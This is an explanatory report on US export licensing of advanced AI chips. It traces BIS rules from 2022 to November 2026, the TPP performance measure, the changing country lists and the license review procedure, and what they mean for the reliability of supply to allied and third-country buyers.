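# US Export Licensing of Advanced AI Chips and the Reliability of Supply for Allies

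## What an advanced AI chip is and why its sale abroad can need a US license

An advanced AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. US companies, especially Nvidia, design most of the top chips. US law requires a license for some sales abroad, meaning the US government's permission for that particular transaction. Whether a sale needs one depends on the chip, the destination country, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with the chip. The requirement can apply even to a chip that has never been in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, issues the rules and grants the licenses. The latest large revision of the rules took effect on 19 November 2026.

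### What the chips do, and why buyers need thousands

Most of the work inside a modern AI model is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying rows of numbers by columns of numbers and adding up the products, many times over. An AI chip has circuits built mainly for this. Nvidia calls them Tensor Cores on its H100, a 2022 chip that people still use as a standard unit of computing power. Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers as 1,979 trillion operations per second. That speed depends on "sparsity", a shortcut that exploits zeros in the data. Without it, the speed is about 990 trillion operations per second.

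Even at that speed, one chip is not enough to train or run a large model. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, which is no longer unusual for a leading developer, would take a single H100 about 320 years at full speed. Ten thousand H100s would take about twelve days, and in practice a good deal longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Memory is the other constraint. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, while a model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so storing the model alone fills ten chips.

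The chips sit in servers that hold four or eight, connected by fast links. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so ten thousand draw up to 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. A buyer at this scale has to arrange land, power and construction long before the last chip arrives, so reliable supply matters more than it would for laptops.

### Who makes them

No country makes these chips alone. Nvidia and its US competitors design them, and factories in Taiwan, chiefly TSMC's, manufacture most of the designs. The high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data comes largely from South Korea. The machines that print the finest circuit patterns come from the Netherlands. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Dutch company ASML as the sole provider of the latest extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. It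 also cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the product reaches its final customer.

Several governments therefore each control a chokepoint, a point in the supply network that others must pass through and that one state can close. CSIS lists the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan among them, and concludes that US action alone is "only so effective" in keeping technology from China. A buyer in Brazil or Thailand worries instead about which government can stop its deliveries.

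Nvidia is by far the largest seller of AI chips, and the United States hosts more AI computing capacity than any other country, but neither fact by itself lets Washington block a shipment from Taipei to Bangkok. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, map 137 elements of the AI supply chain, separating where companies have their headquarters from where production happens. Swiss companies supply nine of the elements and Switzerland hosts one, while Vietnamese companies supply one and Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link establishes government control. For that, a state also needs a law that applies to the product outside its borders. According to CSIS, no allied country has a meaningful equivalent of the US rule on foreign-made goods. The Dutch government, for example, has required a license to export some lithography machines since 2023,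 but it has no comparable rule for chips that a Taiwanese factory makes with them.

### How US law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department handles exports of weapons themselves. The legal basis for the EAR is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS can require a license for an item on its control list, for exports to a named company, or for a particular use, whatever the item's usual status. It can also restrict how US citizens and companies help certain projects abroad, even when no controlled item is transferred. The main control list entries for AI chips are 3A090, which covers the high-performance chips themselves, and 4A090, which covers computers and related equipment containing them.

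BIS does not always write the rules it signs. It described the November 2026 rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets this wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government over whether to issue the rule at all. The text may change again, because BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which took effect immediately but is open for comment until 19 January 2027.

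The wording of that rule reflects Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), under which federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order's text, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term to mean the same as the old one and leaves earlier regulations unchanged. An "SI semiconductor" in a November 2026 document is therefore an AI chip.

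Three kinds of movement can need a license:

- An *export* sends an item out of the United States, say from California to Germany.
- A *reexport* sends it from one foreign country to another, say from Germany to Brazil.
- An *in-country transfer* changes its user or its use within one foreign country. The item need not move at all: as WilmerHale notes, BIS treats a switch from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer, even if the chips stay in the same racks.

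These requirements apply only if the item is "subject to the EAR". An item shipped from a US warehouse clearly is. A chip made in a Taiwanese factory is covered through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reason in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024): manufacturers outside the United States produce many of the chips it wants to control, and they rely on US software, technology or tools. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a lawyers' commentary on the same rule, emphasizes how far it reaches. The rule can cover a product that contains no US parts and never passes through a US port.

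The foreign-direct product rule for AI chips is paragraph (h) of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*.

1. The item must be of a listed kind, such as a 3A090 chip or a 4A090 server.
2. It must have the right sort of US ancestry. Either it is the direct product of specified technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR, or it comes from a plant that is the direct product of specified US technology or software. One "major component" of the plant is enough, and that means any equipment essential to production, testing equipment included.
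3. The destination or the customer must fall within the rule's scope. In the text of November 2024 that meant certain groups of countries, plus companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, China among them. The scope has since become worldwide, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS kept it so in November 2026.

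An advanced chip factory will almost always meet the test for reliance on US technology. Discussing a related rule on chipmaking equipment, CSIS observed that a definition of "US-origin" based on the use of US machines covers effectively every chip on earth.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a license. For example, Nvidia designed the H100 in California, but a factory in Taiwan makes the chip and a Taiwanese company builds it into a server. Even if the chip never enters the United States, it is subject to the EAR and remains so inside the foreign-made server. If a Thai company buys the server, the shipment from Taiwan to Thailand is a reexport, and it has needed a license since November 2026 because Thailand is one of the countries BIS has newly listed. If a German company buys it, the destination alone does not trigger a license requirement, but the chip remains subject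 to the EAR in Germany. If the German company sold the server to the Thai one two years later, it would be making its own reexport and would have to check the rules in force at that time.

### Measuring a chip

BIS needs a number to decide which chips count as advanced, and its main one is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

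Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, which is 1,979 trillion without it. The regulatory measure uses the figure without sparsity, and multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit calculation gives the same result because the chip runs at half the speed, 989.5 trillion operations per second, on numbers twice as long. The formula includes bit length because chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so a count of raw operations would make the same chip look twice as powerful at 8 bits as at 16.

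BIS adds up the scores of a group of chips and calls the sum aggregate TPP. The November 2026 rule has a threshold of 12,000,000 for data centers that provide computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. An H100 scores 15,832, so a group of H100s crosses the threshold at 758 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the news site TechCrunch's figure of about 750. Housing 758 H100s takes 95 eight-chip servers, and the chips together draw about half a megawatt. If each chip scored twice as high as an H100, half as many would reach the threshold.

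TPP measures a chip's peak arithmetic performance, which is only part of what makes the chip useful. BIS's first controls, in October 2022, combined a performance threshold with a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with others. US designers responded with slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and BIS later judged, according to CSIS, that these offered "nearly comparable" capability for training models. In October 2023 BIS replaced the data-exchange criterion with one for performance density. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) says this was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many smaller chips. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to certain high-bandwidth memory. A buyer who designs a data center around a chip just below the threshold therefore risks a rule change that covers it, and the rules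 have so far changed about once a year.

### Three ways to judge an application

When a license is required, the regulations also set the starting point for BIS officials' review. Under a *presumption of approval*, officials grant the license unless they find a reason not to. Under a *presumption of denial*, they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under *case-by-case review*, they start with no presumption and weigh the application against a set of factors.

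BIS has used all of them for AI chips, sometimes at the same time. Under the October 2023 rules, according to Mondaq, an application to ship to Saudi Arabia or Vietnam had a presumption of approval if the customer had no parent company in an arms-embargoed country, while an application to ship to China had a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The November 2026 rule also prescribes case-by-case review for the newly listed countries. According to National Law Review, officials are to consider US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely it cooperates with BIS on enforcement.

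Case-by-case review was thus a looser policy for China and a tighter one for Thailand, which had not needed a license on grounds of destination before. On paper, a Thai applicant at the end of 2026 is in a weaker position than a Saudi applicant was at the end of 2023. Thai and Chinese applications do not have equal chances, since the factors will weigh very differently for each. But a company can learn little about its own odds from the term "case-by-case", and two of the factors concern its government's conduct, over which it has little control.

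Five years is not a long planning period for a data center. When a Malaysian company drew up a five-year plan in late 2023, the rules BIS had just issued did not list Malaysia among the destinations that required a license. The company could reasonably have assumed that US licensing would not affect it. Three years into the plan, Malaysia was on the list, even if nothing about the company or its chips had changed. What would a buyer have to know today to count on supply for the next five years?

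## Which buyers need a license, and how the list has changed since 2022

Whether a buyer needs a license depends mostly on where the chips will be located and where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. Either location can trigger a license requirement by itself. The US government has changed the list of countries several times since 2022, including twice in 2026.

### Where the chips stand and who owns the buyer

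BIS sorts countries into lettered and numbered groups, and one country can belong to several. Group D:1 covers countries that the US government considers a general national security concern, D:4 covers those where the concern is missile technology, and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo. Groups A:5 and A:6 cover partners that get easier terms. BIS requires a license to export AI chips to any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 unless that country is also in A:5 or A:6. It has also added six countries to this requirement by name: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

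Ownership matters most for Chinese companies. Any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau needs a license wherever it operates. A Beijing company therefore needs one for its data center in Frankfurt, while a German operator that doesn't need one now would need one for its next delivery if a Chinese group bought it. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS maintains that the requirement has always covered sales in which a Chinese company is the direct or indirect purchaser, even if someone else receives the goods.

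A US parent company has the opposite effect, but only in some countries. The table shows the license rules as of December 2026 for a server of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are newer and much faster than the H100. It does not cover the separate control on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

| Owner of the data center | Site | License needed? | Starting point of the review |
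|---|---|---|---|
| German company | Frankfurt | No | |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Frankfurt | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Malaysian company | Frankfurt | No | |
| Malaysian company | Malaysia | Yes | Case by case |
| German company | Malaysia | Yes | Case by case |
| Microsoft | Malaysia | No, if the exporter files reports | |
| Microsoft | Saudi Arabia | Yes | Presumption of approval |
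| Microsoft | Abu Dhabi | No, because BIS lists the company by name | |

Some of these answers are odd. The German company needs no license at home but competes at a disadvantage with Microsoft in Malaysia, although Germany is one of the closest US allies. A Malaysian company would find it easier to build in Frankfurt than in its own country. The Saudi applicant also still gets a more favorable review than the Malaysian one. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports a presumption of approval for D:1 and D:4 destinations and for the Emirates. This pattern is hard to derive from any single principle and makes more sense as the result of several rules, each written to fix a problem with the one before.

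### From China to forty-five places

The October 2022 controls primarily targeted exports to, and operations in, China and Macau, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Buyers elsewhere, such as those in Dubai or Hanoi, were largely unaffected.

Over the following year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) saw Chinese companies obtain restricted chips, or the use of them, through third countries. In response, BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* extended the license requirement to countries in groups D:1 and D:4. It also introduced a test of where a buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so that a Chinese company could not simply order through a foreign branch.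 Mondaq's list of destinations from that time has 45 names, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. Because approval was presumed, a Gulf company faced paperwork and delay more than refusal.

No EU member was on that list, and neither were Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore or Malaysia.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the license requirement from destinations BIS had listed to all destinations. BIS wrote exceptions to the requirement that sorted the world into three tiers.

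The top tier had 18 members besides the United States. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists them: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A license exception let suppliers ship to these countries without applying for a license. The bottom tier consisted of the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, for which officials would presume that license applications should be denied.

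Every other country was in the middle tier, where officials would presume approval until the country reached a cap. The basic cap was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, and it was the same for India as for Iceland. That comes to just under 50,000 H100s per country, which together draw about 35 megawatts.

Small orders did not need a license. Each final recipient could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million per calendar year, in any number of shipments. That is equivalent to 1,699 H100s, which would be enough for a university or a hospital group, but a company training large models would soon need more.

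Large builders could also seek a standing authorization called validated end user status, which came in two kinds. A company from the US or certain allied countries could seek a "universal" authorization and build almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, as long as it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries and put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. A company from the middle tier could seek only a "national" authorization, for specified places and up to a specified scale. This difference explains some of the resentment that followed. Under the 7% limit, a US cloud company with a million H100s, for example, could have put 70,000 of them in Poland, more than Poland's whole basic cap.

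The middle tier included Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India. In all, it covered 17 of the 27 EU members and 19 of the 31 countries allied with the United States in NATO. The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about limits on selected member states, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The limits also conflicted with the free movement of goods in the EU's single market, since a server sent on from Germany to Poland would have been a reexport to a capped country.

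The cap of 50,000 H100s was probably more than most middle-tier countries would have bought by 2027, and a presumption of approval is fairly favorable to buyers. But the rule left the objecting countries worse off however many chips they bought. Polish and Swiss buyers, who had needed no license before January 2025, were now in the same tier as Saudi buyers. Governments planning national computing programs also had to take into account that Washington could change the cap.

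### A worldwide requirement that BIS did not enforce

Most of the rule's compliance requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). On 13 May, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and US partners had been protesting. BIS cited damage to relations with the downgraded countries as one of its reasons for the decision.

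The requirement was not repealed, however. The eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* (2026), the government's continuously updated text of the regulation, still required a license on 8 June 2026 for the most capable chips "to or within any destination worldwide". As worded, that paragraph covered buyers in Warsaw and even Berlin, so for about eighteen months they relied on an announcement that BIS would not enforce the requirement against them. In practice, BIS enforced it only for the older D:1, D:4 and D:5 destinations and for companies with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

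Deliveries could continue under this arrangement, but it was a weaker basis for a five-year plan, because an agency can withdraw a promise not to enforce a rule more easily than it can write a new rule. BIS had promised a replacement in May 2025 but had not issued one by the end of the year.

In early March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that Commerce Department officials had drafted regulations requiring companies to get US approval for virtually all exports of AI chips. The rules would have given Washington broad control over whether other countries could build AI data centers, and under what conditions. Those conditions reportedly included investing in the United States. The government never published the draft, so the order-size thresholds reported at the time, about 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips, are known only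 from second-hand accounts.

Unlike the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, the draft had no exempt tier for allies. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let buyers in Japan, Germany and 16 other countries continue as before, while the draft would have required them to ask permission like buyers everywhere else. The two administrations disagreed about most things in this field, but no foreign country was exempt under both proposals.

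Bloomberg Law warned that officials might substantially change the draft or shelve it, and they shelved it. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the Office of Management and Budget, which runs the interagency review of draft rules, listed it as withdrawn on Friday 13 March, about a week after the first report. An administration official called the discussions preliminary, but a draft that has reached interagency review is further along than an idea in a memo. A careful buyer in Tokyo would take it as evidence that some officials in Washington wanted power over allied purchases, and that others, or the protests, stopped them this time.

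### The guidance of May 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced narrower license requirements with a worldwide one. Once BIS decided not to enforce that rule, a company could argue that nothing prevented it from selling to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese group, for example, because Malaysia was not on the list of destinations.

BIS rejected this reading on 31 May 2026. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the guidance said that the license requirement BIS introduced in November 2023 for companies with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau had remained in full force, wherever those companies were. Such a subsidiary still needs a license in Singapore, the Emirates or Malaysia, for example (Mondaq, 2026). An exporter therefore has to trace the buyer's ownership as well as check the delivery address.

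In BIS's view, the guidance only restated existing law. But for sellers who had read the May 2025 announcement as less restrictive, it meant that a year of sales they had thought lawful might have been violations. Foreign buyers with no Chinese parent were unaffected, except that their suppliers now had more reason to ask who owned them.

### The Emirates: a favored country that still needs licenses

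Six weeks later the Emirates got a regime of their own. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS took the country out of Group D:4 and put it into A:5, among the most favored partners. Normally such a move would end the license requirement for AI chips. BIS kept the requirement anyway and exempted particular recipients:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors.
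- Two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42. Their exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep it.
- Eight US companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary consults the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and has 30 days to decide. A data center operator in Abu Dhabi therefore has to check whether it is on the list, because its country's status alone no longer determines whether it needs a license.

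Law firms disagree about whether the November 2026 rule imposed a new license requirement on the Emirates. Holland & Knight says it did, while A&O Shearman and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) both say that BIS preserved the July arrangement. The regulations support the second reading. Emirati buyers have been subject to a license requirement since 2023, when the Emirates joined the list of destinations, and in July BIS wrote that it would "continue enforcing the license requirement" there except for approved recipients. For the most capable chips, BIS relied on the worldwide requirement that was still in the regulations. When it abolished that requirement in November, it had to name the Emirates separately, because a country in A:5 would otherwise no longer have been covered. A&O Shearman adds that applications from the Emirates carry a presumption of approval.

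### The country list of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed the worldwide license requirement. The law now matches what BIS had been doing since May 2025, so buyers in Germany or Poland no longer depend on a promise of non-enforcement to avoid applying for a license. BIS also restored the D:1, D:4 and D:5 requirements as standalone rules.

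The bad news was for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says that they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there are more likely than usual to end up with users who may not have them. Legal 500 puts the number of covered countries at roughly 45 after the addition, up from about 40. (The firms count differently, as the longer list from 2023 shows.)

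Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in these five countries, provided that the exporter files monthly reports. The BIS web page *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* gives instructions for these reports and warns that they may change. The exemption suggests that BIS worries about who controls the chips in Malaysia, not only about their being there. Yet it does not cover Japanese, German or British owners. A Japanese cloud company expanding into Thailand has to apply for a license and wait for a decision, while its US competitors can take delivery without one.

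Under the BIS rules, the Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Buyers are likely to get little warning, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual requirements to propose a rule, take comments first and delay its start. The July rule took effect on the day it went on public display. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) dates the November announcement to the 15th, and the new requirements took effect four days later, on the 19th. Shipments already on their way could go ahead under the old terms if they arrived within 30 days, but this exception did not cover servers that a Thai company had paid for and that were still in a Taiwanese warehouse.

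BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and that the consequences might include import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, a lower status in the US export control system, and penalties against foreign companies involved. A lower status would be the reverse of the upgrade the Emirates received in July. Import restrictions would reach well beyond chips, so lax customs checks on servers could hurt a country's furniture or car-parts exporters.

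Israel is not on the destination list, so Israeli buyers need no license based on location. But the rule also covers factories that make advanced chips for outside designers, and Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized". Unless BIS has already approved a designer individually, the factory needs a license to deliver that designer's chips, even to a customer in a friendly country.

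### Is the risk in Singapore higher than normal?

BIS gives no diversion rate in the rule's summary, so outsiders can't easily check the finding. Since early 2025, Singapore's government has replied that Nvidia booked about 22% of its revenue in Singapore, but customers used only about 1% of the chips there. Companies often pay through a Singapore office for servers that go somewhere else.

This is good evidence against the suspicion that a fifth of Nvidia's output was entering Singapore and vanishing, but it doesn't rule out smuggling. A smuggler could use a Singapore company as the buyer on paper and have the servers delivered to a third country. The sale would then be part of the large share of revenue that never corresponded to chips in Singapore. Most of that share surely comes from ordinary data centers, but the two percentages don't show how much.

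The license requirement also doesn't fit this second suspicion well. It covers shipments to or within Singapore, which are the 1%. If a Singapore company orders servers for delivery from Taiwan to Japan, Singapore's listing makes no difference because Singapore is not the destination. If the servers go to Malaysia, they need a license because Malaysia is listed. The new requirement therefore fits best if the problem is chips that arrive in Singapore and then leave again. Prosecutors there think this happens. In February 2025 they charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. The case is evidence that chips leak through Singapore, but also that its government pursues leaks.

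Judging whether the risk is "higher than normal" requires comparing the share of delivered chips that were diverted in Singapore with the share in an ordinary country. The finding may well be right, but without that comparison, neither BIS's wording nor Singapore's percentages establish it.

Malaysia's trade ministry responded in July 2025 by requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice, for the export, transshipment or transit of US AI chips. BIS added Malaysia to the list anyway sixteen months later, which officials in Jakarta and Bangkok will have noticed. The permit requirement may still help Malaysian applicants, since US officials are supposed to consider how well a country's own controls work.

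### The same three countries under each regime

Under the requirements enforced so far, a German-owned buyer in Germany has never needed a license. Whether a local buyer needs one changed once in Singapore, in November 2026, and twice in the Emirates, in 2023 and July 2026. Anyone planning years ahead should also count written rules that were not enforced, because those rules nearly required a license even for buyers in Germany. The table covers local buyers with no Chinese parent; buyers with one have needed a license in all three countries since November 2023.

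| Date | Regime | Germany | Singapore | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First controls, aimed at China and Macau | No license | No license | No license |
| 17 November 2023 | Wider list of destinations | No license | No license | License, presumption of approval |
| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Exempt as a close ally | License above small orders, with a country cap | License above small orders, with a country cap |
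| 13 May 2025 | Non-enforcement | Requirement on the books, not enforced | Requirement on the books, not enforced | License still enforced |
| March 2026 | Draft worldwide rule, withdrawn on 13 March | Would have needed approval | Would have needed approval | Would have needed approval |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese-owned companies | No change | No change | No change |
| 10 July 2026 | Special rule for the Emirates | No change | No change | License, except for government agencies and listed companies |
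| 19 November 2026 | Rule now in force | No license | License, case-by-case review; US-owned recipients exempt | License, presumption of approval; July exemptions kept |

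## How an application is decided and how long it takes

The legal limit for deciding a license application is 90 days. Some exporters have waited more than a year, but no published figure shows how long BIS takes to decide applications for AI chips. All controlled goods go through the same procedure, but the criteria vary, and the most detailed ones for AI chips are in a rule about China.

### From filing to answer

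If a Thai company orders Nvidia servers from a manufacturer in Taiwan, the seller usually applies for the license, because it would break the law by shipping without one. For goods leaving the United States, the applicant has to be in the United States, but for a reexport like this one, the Taiwanese seller can apply itself or use a US agent. The buyer therefore depends on the applicant's paperwork and has to give the applicant a lot of information about its owners, customers and plans.

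Applicants file with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) through an online system called SNAP-R. They name the purchaser, any intermediaries, the company receiving the servers and the end user, and give the classification, quantity, value and intended use of the goods. BIS estimates that its standard form takes 29.7 minutes to fill in, which can't include much of the work of collecting the evidence.

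BIS then sends the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, each of which can recommend approval or denial. If a department doesn't answer within 30 days, BIS may treat it as having no objection. An executive order from 1995 sets out what happens if the departments disagree:

| Step | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the application and refer it | BIS | 9 | 9 |
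| Recommend approval or denial | State, Defense and Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Settle a disagreement | Chair of the Operating Committee, a Commerce official | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal, then majority vote | Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 + 11 | 69 |
| Appeal, then majority vote | Export Administration Review Board, at cabinet level | 5 + 11 | 85 |
| Appeal to the President | Any department that lost the vote | 5 | 90 |

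Only departments can make these appeals. The exporter has no part in them, and the President has no deadline.

The 90 days exclude some waiting, such as time BIS spends checking the buyer on site or seeking assurances from the buyer's government, and any delay the applicant agrees to. On-site checks can't explain many delays, because BIS made only 54 before licensing in fiscal 2025, against 1,786 after shipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. If BIS misses the deadline, the applicant doesn't automatically get the license.

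An approved license covers particular parties, goods and quantities, usually for four years. If the Thai company later doubles the size of its data center, the seller will have to apply again.

If BIS intends to deny an application, it first sends the applicant a notice explaining why, in as much detail as it thinks national security allows, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. Once the denial is final, the applicant has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS. The applicant has little recourse after that, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts licensing from the usual court review of agency decisions. The applicant can still reapply, perhaps for fewer chips or with stricter security.

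### What "case by case" leaves to officials

The published factors for Thailand, Malaysia and the other newly listed countries, such as a government's cooperation with BIS, are broad. They have no published weights, and there is no score that an applicant has to reach.

The criteria for China are much more specific. In its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. It has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, but more and faster memory. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, excludes designs made only for export. The exporter then has to meet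 these conditions:

- It certifies that US supply is sufficient, that the sale will not delay orders from US customers, and that making the chips will not take factory capacity away from chips for US users.
- Total exports of the model to China and Macau stay at or below 50% of the volume shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests every shipment, though it may test a sample and not each chip. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal.
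- The exporter describes how the recipient screens its customers and secures its site. It also lists any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and confirms that the chips are not for military use.

The volume cap counts all deliveries since the model went on sale. If US customers have received a million H200s, China and Macau together can receive 500,000, or a third of the combined total. Once US customers move on to newer chips, the cap for the H200 stops rising.

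The testing requirement also affects the route. Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States, so chips from a Taiwanese factory have to pass through the United States on their way to China. If the seller ships them directly from Taiwan, officials still presume denial. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it names another.

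Meeting every condition removes the presumption of denial but doesn't entitle the exporter to a license. BIS and the other departments still decide whether to grant one, and BIS calls the policy "discretionary". An exporter selling to a Chinese buyer knows what evidence it needs to remove the presumption, while one selling to a Thai buyer has only the broad factors to guide it.

The Commerce Department approved many chips for China despite the conditions. RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026), a tabloid report on records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman released, says the department approved exports of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Part of that period falls before the January rule, and we can't calculate an approval rate without the number of chips refused. Approved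 chips are not necessarily delivered, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

The law treats license applications as confidential, so these figures became public only when a congressional chairman released them. BIS publishes totals but not individual decisions with reasons. A second Thai applicant therefore can't study why the first one failed, as a company could with court judgments or patent decisions.

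Some former officials see confidentiality as an advantage. Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the duties of the under secretary during Trump's first term, said the move from country caps to confidential, case-by-case requirements "threaded the needle", according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, Transport Topics' reprint of a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026. Officials can fit conditions to a particular buyer and avoid telling smugglers what to hide, but law-abiding buyers also can't find out what would satisfy the officials.

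### US customers first

The supply test in the January rule puts US buyers ahead of Chinese ones. It protects existing and new US orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, not only for the model going to China. If a Chinese company orders H200s in March and a Californian company orders a newer chip in April, the exporter is not allowed to fill the Chinese order when doing so would delay the Californian one beyond normal lead times.

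The test doesn't apply to sales to Thailand or Germany, but it doesn't protect buyers there either. If a Chinese order delayed a delivery to Tokyo, the exporter could still truthfully certify that no US customer had to wait. The rule explicitly gives priority only to American buyers, and only over Chinese ones. BIS could add the same certification to applications for other countries without proposing the change first.

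The GAIN AI Act would have put a similar priority in statute. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, wanted US companies to have first claim on AI chips before sellers could send them to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia, with White House backing, got Congress to drop the bill from the annual defense package in 2025. Compared with the January rule, the bill would mainly make the priority harder to undo, because BIS can withdraw the supply test it wrote, whereas only Congress could repeal a statute.

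As of December 2026, the GAIN AI Act is not law and is not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders have agreed to put into this year's defense package. Banks has moved on to one of those three, the AI Overwatch Act. It would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress had not passed the package when Eastland wrote on 4 December.

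The AI Overwatch Act could also lengthen the procedure for exports to China. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that the bill, as introduced in the House, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licenses, and that Congress could block a license during that time by passing a joint resolution.

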